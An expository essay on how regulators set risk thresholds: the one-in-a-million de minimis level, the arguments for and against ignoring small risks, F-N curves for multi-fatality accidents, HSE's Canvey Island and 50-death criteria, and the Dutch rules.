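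Stanley and colleagues define individual risk too broadly, however, as the total from every hazard a person meets at work and at home. HSE's 1992 limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 per year, covers the risk from a single large plant. By HSE's 2001 figures, the average person's yearly risk of death from accidents and other external causes was 1 in 4,064, more than twice that limit. If the limit covered every hazard, the average person would be in the unacceptable band even without any chemical plants.

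HSE applied the one-in-a-million level to the risk of dying "from some particular cause" without saying how broad a cause could be. An operator could count a whole factory as one cause, or count each tank in it as a separate cause. Counting each tank separately would allow a much higher total risk.

Another mistake makes the limits too strict. Some companies reason that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the limit for ten people must be one in a million. Stanley and colleagues point out that the limit on individual risk stays the same however many people are exposed.

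Companies can also confuse the chance that an accident kills somebody with the chance that it kills a particular person. Suppose an accident has a 5 in a million chance of happening in a year and would kill one member of a five-person shift, with each equally likely to be the victim. Each worker's annual risk from it is then one in a million. A company that compares 5 in a million with the limit for individuals will overstate the risk fivefold and may buy a safety system it does not need. Errors that understate the risk leave a plant with too little protection.

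The consultants' evidence is mainly examples from their own work, and they do not estimate how common the mistakes are. But they also cite a 2009 report by HSE and its laboratory, which found that companies generally gave poor justifications for the risk targets they used in this kind of analysis.

Stanley and colleagues simplify the lowest band by describing a risk below one in a million as acceptable "without the need for further expenditure". That is close to what HSE wrote in 1992, but not to the 2001 guidance they cite.

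## Reasons given for ignoring small risks, and objections to them

The FDA adopted a one-in-a-million risk threshold in 1977 with only a brief defence, and over the next decade scholars asked what could justify ignoring a risk of that size. Many of them met at a workshop in Washington in 1985, and *De Minimis Risk* (Whipple 1987) collects their papers. Defenders of such thresholds have compared small risks with natural ones, pointed to the risks people already run, noted that nobody could detect the harm, and argued that regulators have better uses for their time.

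### Natural hazards and everyday behaviour

The comparison with nature was easiest to make for radiation, because everyone receives a natural dose and scientists had measured it well. In 1978 the physicist Alvin Weinberg and a colleague proposed ignoring any man-made dose smaller than the standard deviation of the natural background, which measures how much the background varies. The National Academies' *Science and Its Limits* puts the standard deviation at about 20 millirems a year, a fifth of the average background. Nobody had found that people who received more natural radiation were less healthy, so an extra dose of that size seemed unimportant.

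However, 20 millirems a year carries a yearly fatal cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, by HSE's 1992 estimate of the danger of radiation. That is ten times HSE's threshold, and the lifetime risk is about 700 times the FDA's. Even for radiation, the hazard best suited to the method, natural variation did not produce a threshold of one in a million.

The philosopher Martin Peterson rejected the whole approach in *What Is a De Minimis Risk?* (2002). *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) summarises his objections and adds others. Some natural hazards, such as the radioactive gas radon, are plainly worth preventing. Many industrial hazards have no natural counterpart. That people already face a natural risk does not show that a company may expose them to an equal additional risk. HSE's table of everyday risks, which ran from rock climbing to lightning, has the same weakness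 if readers take it as a justification and not just a guide to scale.

Other writers used human behaviour as the benchmark. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon argued that a man of 56 ignores the chance that he will die within the next day, about 1 in 10,000, and concluded that people could ignore any smaller probability. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr applied similar reasoning to technology, inferring what risks society accepts from the risks people already run in return for benefits. According to the encyclopedia entry *Acceptable Risk*, this "revealed-preference" method assumes that society has reached a nearly optimal balance of risks and benefits by trial and error.

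Joshua Menkes and Scott Frey challenged that assumption in Whipple's collection. They argued that today's pattern of risks comes from political and economic relations, and that a regulator who copies the pattern treats those relations as legitimate. People may run a risk because they have never heard of it or cannot afford to avoid it. Behaviour also shows which risks people accept, not which ones they ignore. A patient may take a drug with dangerous side effects because the benefit is large, but only after thinking hard about the danger.

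### Harm too rare to detect

Some defenders of thresholds would ignore any risk so small that nobody could ever establish whether the harm had happened. A one-in-a-million risk of a common disease such as cancer is easily that small. If a quarter of people die of cancer anyway, scientists would have to follow about 750 billion people before one extra death per million amounted to two standard deviations of chance variation, a common test of statistical significance.

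But risks much larger than one in a million can also be undetectable. Among 230 million people, roughly the American population of the early 1980s, a carcinogen could cause 13,000 extra deaths and the total number of cancer deaths would still be within two standard deviations of the expected number. A regulator who ignored every undetectable risk would therefore ignore a lifetime risk of about 1 in 17,500.

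Detectability also depends on how common the disease already is. Peterson borrowed an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which three substances each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point, so each kills about five people in a group of 1,000. If almost nobody would otherwise die of the disease, doctors can identify all five victims. If ten would have died anyway, statisticians may detect an excess but cannot tell which deaths the substance caused. If a hundred would have died anyway, statisticians cannot distinguish the five extra deaths from chance variation, even though the harm is the same as in the other two cases.

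The legal scholar Matthew Adler adds in *Why De Minimis?* (2007) that proof matters more to courts than to regulators, because a court has to show what caused a death that has already happened, while a regulator tries to prevent deaths and needs only to know that they are likely. Some very unlikely causes of death are easy to identify afterwards, while a death from a much larger risk may be impossible to trace. For example, if two companies each gave the same person a 1 in 10 chance of cancer and the person became ill, it might be impossible to prove which company was responsible, but no one would call either risk negligible.

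### Saving regulators' time

Cyril Comar made the practical case for a threshold in a 1979 editorial in *Science*, which Whipple reprinted. Comar directed environmental assessment at the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the American power industry. He began by comparing a small added risk with the risks people already faced. In 1975, an American child aged one to four had a 1 in 1,425 chance of dying, and an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 would have raised it to 1.014 in 1,425.

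Comar recommended eliminating any risk that brought no benefit or was easy to avoid, however small. He said society should eliminate other risks above about 1 in 10,000 per year unless the benefits were clearly greater, ignore those below about 1 in 100,000 "for the time being", and study those in between. Comar conceded that the victim of a one-in-a-million catastrophe suffers the whole harm, but he argued, without giving figures, that attempts to protect an unfortunate few tend to increase the risks to everyone else. His lower level was ten times HSE's later threshold. If every American had faced a 1 in 100,000 risk of death in 1975, about 2,100 would have died from it that year.

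Whipple, who worked at the same institute, observed that all regulators already ignore some risks. The FDA, for example, has never seriously considered banning food additives that contain one or two radioactive molecules, since nearly everything does. An explicit threshold would make regulation more predictable for companies and spare scientists from giving opinions on risks too small to study. *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment* similarly supports thresholds as a way to allocate scarce resources, but adds that an agency setting one should consider the risk to the population as well as to individuals.

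EPA's radiation programme preferred the phrase "below regulatory concern" to "de minimis", which implies that society need not care about the risk. "Below regulatory concern" implies only that an agency with a limited budget can do more good elsewhere, though the harm still counts. This is the more defensible reason for a threshold, but it does not support a fixed number. If the purpose is to use an agency's time well, the threshold should rise when staff are scarce and fall when a hazard is cheap to remove or affects many people.

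The threshold's modest meaning may also be hard to preserve. Richard Ayres warned the 1985 workshop that a threshold would give undeserved moral legitimacy to creating small risks. Courts might then limit compensation to victims, and agencies might find it harder to regulate the same risks later.

### Adding risks up and dividing them

A person who faces a thousand independent hazards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing them, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by one of them. That total is ten times HSE's upper limit for a member of the public if the risks are yearly, or ten times the ceiling EPA set for benzene emissions if they are lifetime cancer risks. A regulator who examined the hazards one by one, as some companies do with possible accidents, could still ignore them all.

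The true total for carcinogens would probably be lower, because agencies use upper-bound estimates. But Menkes and Frey warned that hazards can interact and do more harm together than separately. They also noted that each agency considers only the risks in its own jurisdiction, so nobody may be responsible for the total.

The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* treats many separate hazards as a greater concern than one hazard that reaches people by many routes. A pesticide may be in a person's water, air and food, but one or two of these usually account for most of the exposure. Drinking water that contained hundreds of chemicals would be more troubling, even if none had a yearly cancer risk above 1 in 10 million, because the total risk from 300 such chemicals could reach 30 in a million per year. One remedy is to set a stricter threshold where there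 are more sources. The FDA's levels for food additives are generally lower than those proposed for radiation, which has far fewer sources.

Whether a hazard falls below the threshold also depends on how a regulator divides it. For example, a pesticide used equally on five crops might give a typical consumer a lifetime cancer risk of 4 in a million. An official who assesses the pesticide as a whole will find that it exceeds one in a million. An official who assesses each crop separately will find five risks of 0.8 in a million and ignore them all, although people are eating the same food. Any risk can be brought below the threshold if it is divided finely enough. Even a 1 in 100 chance of death can be divided into 20,000 risks of 1 in 2 million.

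A rule can specify in advance which unit to assess, such as everything released by one factory, but the choice of unit then matters as much as the choice of threshold. An AI regulator would likewise have to decide whether to assess each system alone or all systems together. Counting expected deaths avoids this problem because the total is the same however an official divides the risks.

### Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma

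Peterson asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million, though he did not conclude that thresholds were useless. He thought the boundary was vague, like the one between short and tall people, but that officials could recognise clear cases on either side. For example, he thought nobody doubted that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion was negligible.

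Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on how many people face it. In an imaginary world of 10²⁰ people, a one-in-a-trillion risk would kill about 100 million. A sensible threshold must therefore vary with context, including population size, and they argue that any such threshold leads to a dilemma.

1. A new chemical gives each of a country's 10 million people a one-in-a-million risk of death. The country has 1,000 towns of 10,000 people, and officials may ignore a risk of this size when it affects no more than 10,000.

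2. Each town council considers its own residents. The chance that anyone in the town will die is about 1 in 100, so every council ignores the risk.

3. The national government considers everyone. It expects ten deaths, and the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000. If the councils decide, the rule has led them to ignore an almost certain death.

4. Officials should therefore apply the rule to the whole population. But that includes people not yet born, and the total risk they face depends on which other chemicals later officials approve. Nobody can carry out such an assessment, so the rule no longer saves any effort.

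If officials may choose which population to consider, the same risk is both negligible and not negligible. The dilemma applies whether the threshold is sharp or vague, and whether it limits the probability of harm or the expected harm. It also applies whether officials ignore risks below the threshold or only treat them differently.

Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson, who study risk regulation, replied in 2023 that a threshold concerns a small chance of death for everyone, not certain death for anyone, and that the world has about 8 billion people, not 10²⁰. Their first point has some support, since societies permit driving although it is certain to kill somebody, but they do so because of its benefits. Lundgren and Stefánsson object only to excluding a risk before deliberation, not to accepting one after it. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to much of HSE's scheme, which concerns tolerating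 risks.

The last step of the dilemma is weaker than the others. An agency can multiply a risk by the number of people now exposed without predicting the distant future, and American agencies often did so in the decisions that Travis and colleagues studied. In the example, that rough calculation would reveal the ten deaths. The dilemma is therefore a stronger objection to a threshold based on individual risk alone than to one that becomes stricter as more people are exposed.

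Lundgren and Stefánsson have another objection, which applies only to rules that ignore small risks completely. A committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the rule treats the paints as equally good. But the safer paint is at least as good whatever happens, and better if a child with the condition visits the playground. Decision theorists call this state-wise dominance, and Lundgren and Stefánsson hold that no good rule should violate it. The objection does not apply to Comar's guidelines, under which officials should eliminate any risk that is easy to avoid, or to HSE's 2001 guidance, which includes a continuing duty to take precautions.

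*Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022) tries to defend the principle of ignoring small risks against two known difficulties. It introduces a kind of risk that depends on how abnormal an outcome would be rather than on its probability. Even if this works, it would not support the one-in-a-million threshold, which is a probability.

### Adler's case against individual risk

Adler asks whether a perfectly rational and conscientious official would ever use a threshold. An official who wants to maximise welfare weighs what happens if a harm occurs against what happens if it does not:

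expected welfare = *p* × *W*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *W*₀

*p* is the probability of the harm, *W*₁ is welfare if it occurs and *W*₀ is welfare if it does not. The weight given to the harm shrinks in proportion to *p*, with no sudden drop to zero. Ignoring the harm overstates expected welfare by *p* × (*W*₀ − *W*₁). For a one-in-a-million risk of death, this error is tiny for one person but large when added up across a whole population, as in HSE's valuations.

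Moral theories that give people a right not to be harmed do not support a threshold either. Adler imagines someone playing Russian roulette with another person, for fun, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes, the player has surely wronged the victim. Most defenders of such rights allow risky actions whose benefits are large enough, but this exception does not set a probability below which a risk can be ignored.

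In another of his examples, a factory process saves $70 million but kills ten more people a year than a cleaner one and exposes individuals to risks as high as 1 in 10,000. At $6 million each, the ten deaths are valued at $60 million, and anyone who takes rights seriously will demand a much better ratio of savings to harm than seven to six. If both the risks and the savings are divided by a hundred, the highest individual risk is only 1 in a million, but the ratio is still seven to six, and the process is just as hard to justify.

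Adler had criticized rules based on individual risk more directly in 2005, arguing that they ignore the number of people exposed. He also objected that they use the frequency of harm among people with a given exposure, when officials need a probability that reflects all the evidence, including doubt about which scientific model is correct. For a carcinogen, that would mean weighting the straight-line and probit estimates by how likely each is to be right.

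Fairness is a good reason to consider individual risk as well as total risk. *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (Shrader-Frechette, 2024) quotes Finkel and Johnson's example of a policy that would remove a 1 in 100 risk of death from each of 1,000 people at a cost of $1 to each of 100 million others. The policy would save ten lives at $10 million each, so a cost-benefit analysis that valued a life at $6 million would reject it. Many people would think that unfair to the thousand. The example supports an upper limit on the risk that anyone should bear, but it gives no reason to ignore small risks that many people share. The National Academies chapter similarly finds limits on individual risk appropriate where individuals face relatively high risks.

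Adler thinks saving effort could justify some thresholds, because officials cannot analyse everything. But tossing a coin would save even more effort, so officials need a way to tell good shortcuts from bad ones. To judge whether a shortcut is worthwhile in a particular case, they would have to know what the full analysis would conclude, and finding that out takes more effort than simply doing the analysis. Adler concludes that some thresholds are probably justified but that nobody has a good method for identifying them. An agency could make some progress by fully analysing a sample of cases and checking how often its threshold gave the wrong answer.

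He also doubts that thresholds keep officials honest. Anyone can check whether a car is exceeding 55 miles per hour, but checking whether a risk exceeds one in a million requires a risk assessment, which experts may dispute.

### What lay people say they would ignore

A 2023 study that included Finkel and Johnson's reply to Lundgren and Stefánsson asked 1,350 lay people to set their own thresholds. One group considered a consumer product that could cause a rare, incurable and rapidly fatal disease. They named a lifetime risk so small that they "would not spend a moment thinking about it", and another so large that they would strongly object to facing it on ethical grounds. A separate group answered similar questions about the cost of regulation. Answers varied widely, and the table gives the typical ones.

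| | Too small to matter | Intolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime risk of premature death | 1 in 770,000 | 1 in 570 |
| Cost per person per year | $25 | $775 |

The lower risk is close to the FDA's one in a million. HSE's threshold, converted to a lifetime risk, is about 54 times higher than the lower risk. The intolerable risk, spread over 70 years, is about 1 in 40,000 per year, a quarter of HSE's upper limit for the public. Going by these answers, HSE's threshold and upper limit are both too lax.

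The answers may not be reliable enough to support that conclusion. Shrader-Frechette notes that 30% of respondents in the risk survey answered none of four elementary probability questions correctly, and only 27% answered three or four correctly. In the cost survey, 63% of the 577 participants got at most one of three questions right. The participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall, so a representative sample might do worse. One person chose 1 in 35 as an intolerable risk because it was the chance of being called on in class without knowing the answer. People who struggle with small probabilities may also have settled near one in a million because the phrase is familiar.

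Shrader-Frechette also questions the scenario. The researchers wanted to study involuntary risks, but people usually choose to buy consumer products and expect some benefit from them. Participants had to suppose that scientists could measure the risk exactly, which is rarely possible. The questionnaire reminded them that risks from different hazards can add up, but did not say how many hazards they already faced. Shrader-Frechette cites an estimate that the typical American's body contains 1,800 toxic chemicals, and suspects that people who knew this would be less willing to call another exposure "effectively zero".

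Even if participants' answers were reliable, they would show only which personal costs and risks people ignore. If a regulation cost every American $25 a year and removed a lifetime risk of 1 in 770,000, the typical participant would consider both the cost and the benefit too small to matter. Across 330 million people, the regulation would prevent about 430 deaths over 70 years and cost about $8 billion a year, or $1.3 billion for each death prevented.

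## Limits on accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on individual risk does not limit how many people can die at once, as in the example of the village heaters and the chlorine tank. Suppose faulty wiring gives each of a city's million residents an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. Another city of a million lies below a dam that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of bursting and drowning everyone. Individual risk is the same in both cities, and so is the expected number of deaths, one per year.

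In any given year, the wiring has about a 63% chance of killing somebody and about a 1 in 9 million chance of killing ten or more people. Over a century it will kill about 100 people. The dam will probably kill nobody in that century, but it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million.

In 1992, HSE described a more ordinary case, a supermarket near a chemical plant, at a spot where a permanent resident would have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a dangerous dose. Someone who shops there for an hour a week has an annual risk of about 1 in 17 million. But the shop is always full of people, so a major accident would be a disaster. HSE therefore treated shops as if they were housing. A shop with 100 people in it at peak times counted as ten houses, and so did a hotel with 25 people.

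### Individual risk, expected deaths and the F-N curve

All three measures start from the same list of possible accidents. Accident *i* happens with yearly frequency *fᵢ*, kills *nᵢ* people, and has a probability *pᵢ* of killing one particular person. For rare accidents:

individual risk = sum of *fᵢ* × *pᵢ*

expected deaths per year = sum of *fᵢ* × *nᵢ*

*F*(*N*) = sum of *fᵢ* for every accident in which *nᵢ* is at least *N*

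*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives the formulas for expected deaths and *F*(*N*). The table applies them to an invented chemical plant.

| Accident | Yearly frequency | Deaths | Expected deaths per year | Yearly frequency of accidents at least this deadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001101 |
| Explosion | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.000101 |
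| Toxic cloud | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The last column gives the F-N curve, which steps down after 1, 10 and 1,000 deaths. Analysts draw it with logarithmic scales on both axes because frequencies and death tolls cover wide ranges.

Adding up *F*(*N*) for every value of *N* gives the expected deaths per year, because an accident that kills ten people is counted ten times, once in each of *F*(1) through *F*(10). For this plant the sum is 0.003, or one death every 333 years. The curve therefore gives the average and shows which sizes of accident produce it. For the city with faulty wiring, *F*(1) is one per year and *F*(2) is zero, since each death is a separate accident. For the city below the dam, *F*(*N*) is one in a million per year for every *N* up to a million.

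But an F-N curve does not show who is at risk. If the fire at the invented plant would always kill the same neighbour, that person's yearly risk is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times HSE's upper limit for the public. The curve would look the same if the victim could be any of 10,000 people. A regulator who wants to protect the most exposed person and also prevent disasters needs a limit on individual risk as well as one on the F-N curve.

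### From Farmer's line to Canvey Island

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British specialist in reactor safety, proposed an early limit that became stricter for larger accidents. The limit was a line on a graph that set how often a reactor might release different amounts of radioactive material, and larger releases had to be rarer. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk that a reactor keeping to Farmer's line would pose to any member of the population, and suggested that this risk would be negligible.

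Farmer's line limited the amount released, not the number of deaths, which would also depend on the wind and how many people lived nearby. An F-N limit puts deaths on the horizontal axis instead, so whoever sets it has to decide how often an accident that kills, say, 500 people may happen.

British officials based their limit on the case of Canvey Island on the Thames, where several industrial installations stood close to people's homes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assessed the danger in 1978 and again later. HSE calculated that the improvements that followed had reduced the chance of a major accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 per year. Parliament debated the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

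The decision gave officials a number with some democratic authority, which few risk limits have. But ministers were deciding about existing installations that the operators had already improved. Their decision shows only that they preferred the remaining risk to the cost of closing or moving the plants. They might have rejected the same risk from a new plant, or accepted a risk twice as high.

In its 1992 nuclear guidance, HSE compared Canvey with other possible disasters. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a tide flowing over it below 1 in 1,000. The predicted yearly chance of an air crash in Britain killing 500 or more people was also 1 in 1,000. HSE concluded that society would tolerate a yearly chance of at most about 1 in 1,000 for a major disaster, and it wanted 1 in 5,000 or lower where possible.

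HSE would have preferred to compare the total expected harm from each kind of accident, which it called the "detriment". This was the sum of the harm to people, the monetary cost of lost land and abandoned plant, and the political effects of shock and disruption, each multiplied by its probability. Nobody could estimate all of these, so HSE chose a nuclear accident that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people and compared its frequency with that of accidents at Canvey. It calculated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would have about the same chance of killing some hundreds of people as the Canvey installations. HSE considered the reactors together because any one of them could cause the accident.

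An appendix to the guidance describes how an advisory committee used Canvey to set a standard for judging the transport of dangerous goods. The committee started from a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of 500 deaths, which it took as the limit for one community. It drew a straight line through that point, so that an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be ten times rarer. A parallel line a thousand times lower marked negligible risk. The committee compared individual ports with both lines and used the upper one for major road and rail routes.

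The committee found a national limit harder to set. It multiplied Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous goods by the tonnage handled across Britain and called the result a "national scrutiny level". A risk near that level warranted a special study, but the committee could not decide whether a risk above it was intolerable. Ministers had judged the risk to one community, and multiplying that risk by tonnage could not show how many communities at similar risk the country would accept.

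### The 50-death criterion

In 2001 HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 per year. The criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical plant one company controls on one site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line carrying dangerous goods. HSE had in mind cases where society has some choice about the hazard, such as a chemical works that keeps operating next to a housing estate. It warned that the criterion might not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

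HSE again gave Canvey as the basis, but it changed the number of deaths. In 1992 it had applied the 1 in 5,000 frequency to accidents with more than 1,500 casualties in one passage and to accidents with 500 deaths in another. The two figures may be compatible, because casualties can include the injured. The 2001 criterion applies the same frequency to accidents with 50 deaths. The transport committee's line allowed an accident killing 50 people once in 500 years, so the new criterion was ten times stricter. HSE did not explain the change when it set out the criterion.

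The 50-death criterion's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year is 200 times higher than one in a million, but it applies to how often an accident may happen to anybody, while HSE's one-in-a-million level applies to the risk to one person. If an accident at this limit would kill exactly 50 of the 10,000 people living around a site, all equally likely to be killed, each resident's yearly risk would be one in a million.

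If the accident would always kill the same 50 people, each of them has a 1 in 5,000 risk, which is twice HSE's upper limit for individuals, so the site would break the individual limit before the 50-death criterion. The 50-death criterion is stricter when the 50 victims could come from a group of more than 100 people. It therefore matters most for hazards such as toxic gas, where the wind determines which part of a town is hit.

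### The Dutch rules and the slope of the line

The Netherlands adopted one in a million per year as the maximum risk of death for an individual from a hazardous site. Its planning rules generally kept homes out of places where a permanent resident's risk would exceed that limit. HSE's limit for the public is a hundred times higher.

For accidents with ten or more deaths, the Dutch added a societal guide value:

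*F*(*N*) = 0.001 / *N*²

Local authorities could allow a risk above this limit if they justified it. The table compares the limit with the two British standards, each extended to other death tolls by assuming that an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. HSE itself gave only the 50-death figure in the middle column.

| Deaths, at least | Canvey line, 1992 | HSE criterion, 2001, extended | Dutch guide value |
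|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The Dutch value is 100 times stricter than the extended HSE criterion for ten deaths and 10,000 times stricter for 1,000. The invented plant from the earlier example would easily meet the HSE criterion but would exceed the Dutch value about tenfold for accidents with ten or more deaths and a thousandfold for those with 1,000. Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, a consultant's review of limits in the oil, gas and chemical industries, found that regulators' upper F-N limits differed by a factor of more than 100. Lewis questioned the merits of the Dutch limit because it was so restrictive.

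The difference grows with the death toll because the lines have different slopes. A straight line on an F-N graph has the formula *F*(*N*) = *C* / *N*ᵅ, where *C* is the permitted frequency for one or more deaths and the slope is −*α*.

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, points out that frequency multiplied by deaths is then the same everywhere on the line. An accident that kills 10 people once a century and one that kills 100 people once in a thousand years both cause 0.1 expected deaths per year, so they fall on the same line. The British transport committee chose this slope because it did not want to give large disasters extra weight.

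With a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. One accident that kills 100 people therefore counts as much as a hundred accidents that kill ten each, although those would kill 1,000 people in total. This extra weight on large accidents is called disaster aversion or scale aversion.

A company can choose a slope between the two. Lewis imagines a company that could survive an accident with ten deaths every 10 years, or one with 100 deaths every 300 years. A line through those points has a slope of about −1.5. If the company has 30 plants and divides the risk equally, each plant can have a ten-death accident at most once every 300 years and a 100-death accident at most once every 9,000. This slope reflects what the company could survive, which may have little to do with how much the victims or the public would lose.

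A slope of −1 is neutral only when comparing one accident with another. If a site has accidents of every size and its curve follows the whole line, its expected deaths depend on the largest possible accident. On the extended HSE line, such a site would cause about 0.075 expected deaths per year if no accident could kill more than 1,000 people, and about 0.14 if the largest could kill a million. The total would keep growing slowly if the line extended to the world's population. With a slope of −2, expected deaths stay below a fixed ceiling however far the line extends.

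### Inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that F-N limits can lead to unreasonable conclusions and are inconsistent. Both problems come from the way a regulator uses the line. A site fails if its curve rises above the line at any point, so only the worst point counts. In symbols, the regulator calculates

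*v* = the largest value of *F*(*n*) / *C*(*n*)

where *C*(*n*) is the permitted frequency, and the site is intolerable if *v* is more than 1.

This can be unreasonable. For example, a line might permit accidents that kill *n* or more people to happen 1/*n* times a year. A site whose only possible accident kills 100 people and happens 0.0101 times a year is just above the line and fails, although it causes only about one expected death per year. Another site's curve runs 1% below the line at every size up to 100 deaths, so it passes, but it causes about five expected deaths per year. Its accidents with 100 deaths are almost as frequent as the first site's, and it also has many smaller ones.

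Evans and Høj restate the proof of inconsistency with the same line. One system has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, and another has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100. Each has a *v* of 1, so each is just tolerable. Evans and Verlander held that the two together should also be just tolerable under a limit that is the sum of the separate limits, 2/*n*. But the combined frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths is 0.11, so the pair's *v* is only 0.11 × 10 / 2 = 0.55. By this measure, combining the systems makes them look much safer, and their accidents could become 80% more frequent with the pair still passing.

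A regulator might keep the limit at 1/*n* because a site's limit should not double when it has two plants. The combined *v* is then 1.1, so two systems that are tolerable separately become intolerable together. The verdict therefore depends on how systems are grouped, whether or not the limit doubles. This matters for HSE's criterion, which applies to everything one company controls on a site. Two neighbouring companies could each pass, and the company formed by their merger could fail, even though the danger had not changed.

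Evans and Verlander recommended minimising expected disutility instead, which is the average harm from accidents. Harm could simply be the number of deaths. The expected deaths from two systems together always equal the sum of the expected deaths from each. In the example, each system causes one expected death per year and the pair causes two. Regulators who are averse to disasters could still use this method by defining harm so that it grows faster than the number of deaths.

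Defenders of F-N curves reply that an average hides the information regulators most need. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use* (O'Donnell, 2009), an account of HSE's work, listed "no significant disadvantages" for the curves. It acknowledged Evans and Verlander's concern but cited a 1998 paper by I. L. Hirst that had considered it. O'Donnell wrote that expected deaths were less informative, and that measures that gave extra weight to large accidents could also produce inconsistent decisions if a developer split a project into parts. For example, if a measure squares the number of deaths, an estate where 100 people could die scores 10,000, but the same estate assessed as ten separate blocks of ten people scores only 1,000 in total.

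The reply is a convincing defence of drawing the curve, which Evans and Verlander's objection does not apply to, but it is less convincing as a defence of using a line to separate tolerable sites from intolerable ones automatically. HSE claimed only that the technique had proved helpful "if used sensibly". Lewis notes that in practice a company may treat the line as a trigger for senior managers to examine a project more closely. Inconsistency does less damage when the line is used this way, because the managers can look at the whole curve before they decide.

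### Whether large disasters deserve extra weight

Disaster aversion can increase the total number of deaths. Suppose a government can afford to prevent either one accident that would kill 100 people or 150 accidents that would each kill one. If it weights each accident by the square of its deaths, the large accident scores 10,000 and the small ones 150 in total. It will prevent the large accident, and 50 more people will die than if it had simply counted deaths. Supporters of extra weight have to justify treating a death in a small accident as less important than a death in a large one.

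In 1992 HSE referred to society's "known extra aversion to multiple loss of life". It suggested that people take many deaths in one accident more seriously than the same number of separate deaths partly because a large accident has other consequences. Chernobyl, for example, caused local disruption, the loss of a power station, and fear in other countries. People also ask who was responsible for safety after a large accident.

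These harms are real, but they are not a reason to count each death more heavily. A regulator could add the cost of abandoned land or lost electricity to the cost of the deaths, as HSE's list of costs implied. This would give great weight to an accident that made a region uninhabitable without killing anyone, which a multiplier on deaths would ignore. The best argument for a multiplier is that nobody can estimate the other harms well and they tend to increase with the death toll, so it can serve as a rough substitute for them. The right slope then depends on how quickly those harms grow with the number of deaths.

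By 2009 HSE was less confident that the public was averse to large death tolls as such. O'Donnell reported that a literature review had found little evidence of this aversion. People reacted more strongly to accidents that they dreaded, that seemed to warn of future dangers, or that they could blame on a business or the government. A second report for HSE found some support for considering scale when making decisions, but the balance of opinion was against including it in the calculation of risk.

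*Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports related research for HSE. In one study, 78 people in small groups compared different ways of dying in an accident. They clearly dreaded train accidents and fires in public places, but the low risk of such deaths roughly cancelled out the dread. The researchers recommended using the same value, about £1.4 million at 2004 prices, for preventing a death in every context they had studied. In another study, people chose as citizens which deaths to prevent. They gave priority to rail passengers over car drivers, but the drivers in the questions were to blame for their own deaths. The researchers estimated that if the drivers had not been to blame, preventing a rail death would have been worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a death on the road.

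These results are evidence against a large multiplier for railway accidents. They are weaker evidence about a disaster that could kill thousands, which the participants did not consider.

In a paper for the railway industry, which Chilton and colleagues discuss, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff argued that using a multiplier wrongly treats society's concern as a magnified version of each person's fear for their own safety. He thought people object to risks that others impose through negligence, recklessness or selfishness, even if the likely harm is small. On this view, a careless landlord may deserve more attention than a well-run chemical plant, although the plant could kill far more people.

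Michael Spackman, who wrote that part of the report, agreed with Wolff about the multiplier. But he objected that blame mostly arises after an accident, while HSE has to set standards beforehand. He also doubted it was fair to spend more on railway safety than passengers' own wish to avoid the risk would justify. Well-chosen road improvements might have prevented 100 times as many deaths for the money spent on one train protection system. Spackman accepted that people may care about the scale of an accident as citizens but not as passengers, and left open whether government should follow such concerns or resist them.

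### The criteria in use

In the Netherlands, the Environment and Planning Act replaced the older rules in January 2024. It kept the one-in-a-million limit for individuals but dropped the requirement to compare plans with the guide value for large accidents. Municipalities now consider societal risk mainly in "attention areas" around hazardous sites, where a fire, an explosion or toxic gas could endanger even people indoors.

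Britain has kept the 50-death criterion as a guideline, and the document containing it was still in use in 2019. HSE was already reviewing some of its societal criteria when it published them in 2001, and in 2009 O'Donnell wrote that Britain still had no widely agreed societal criteria.

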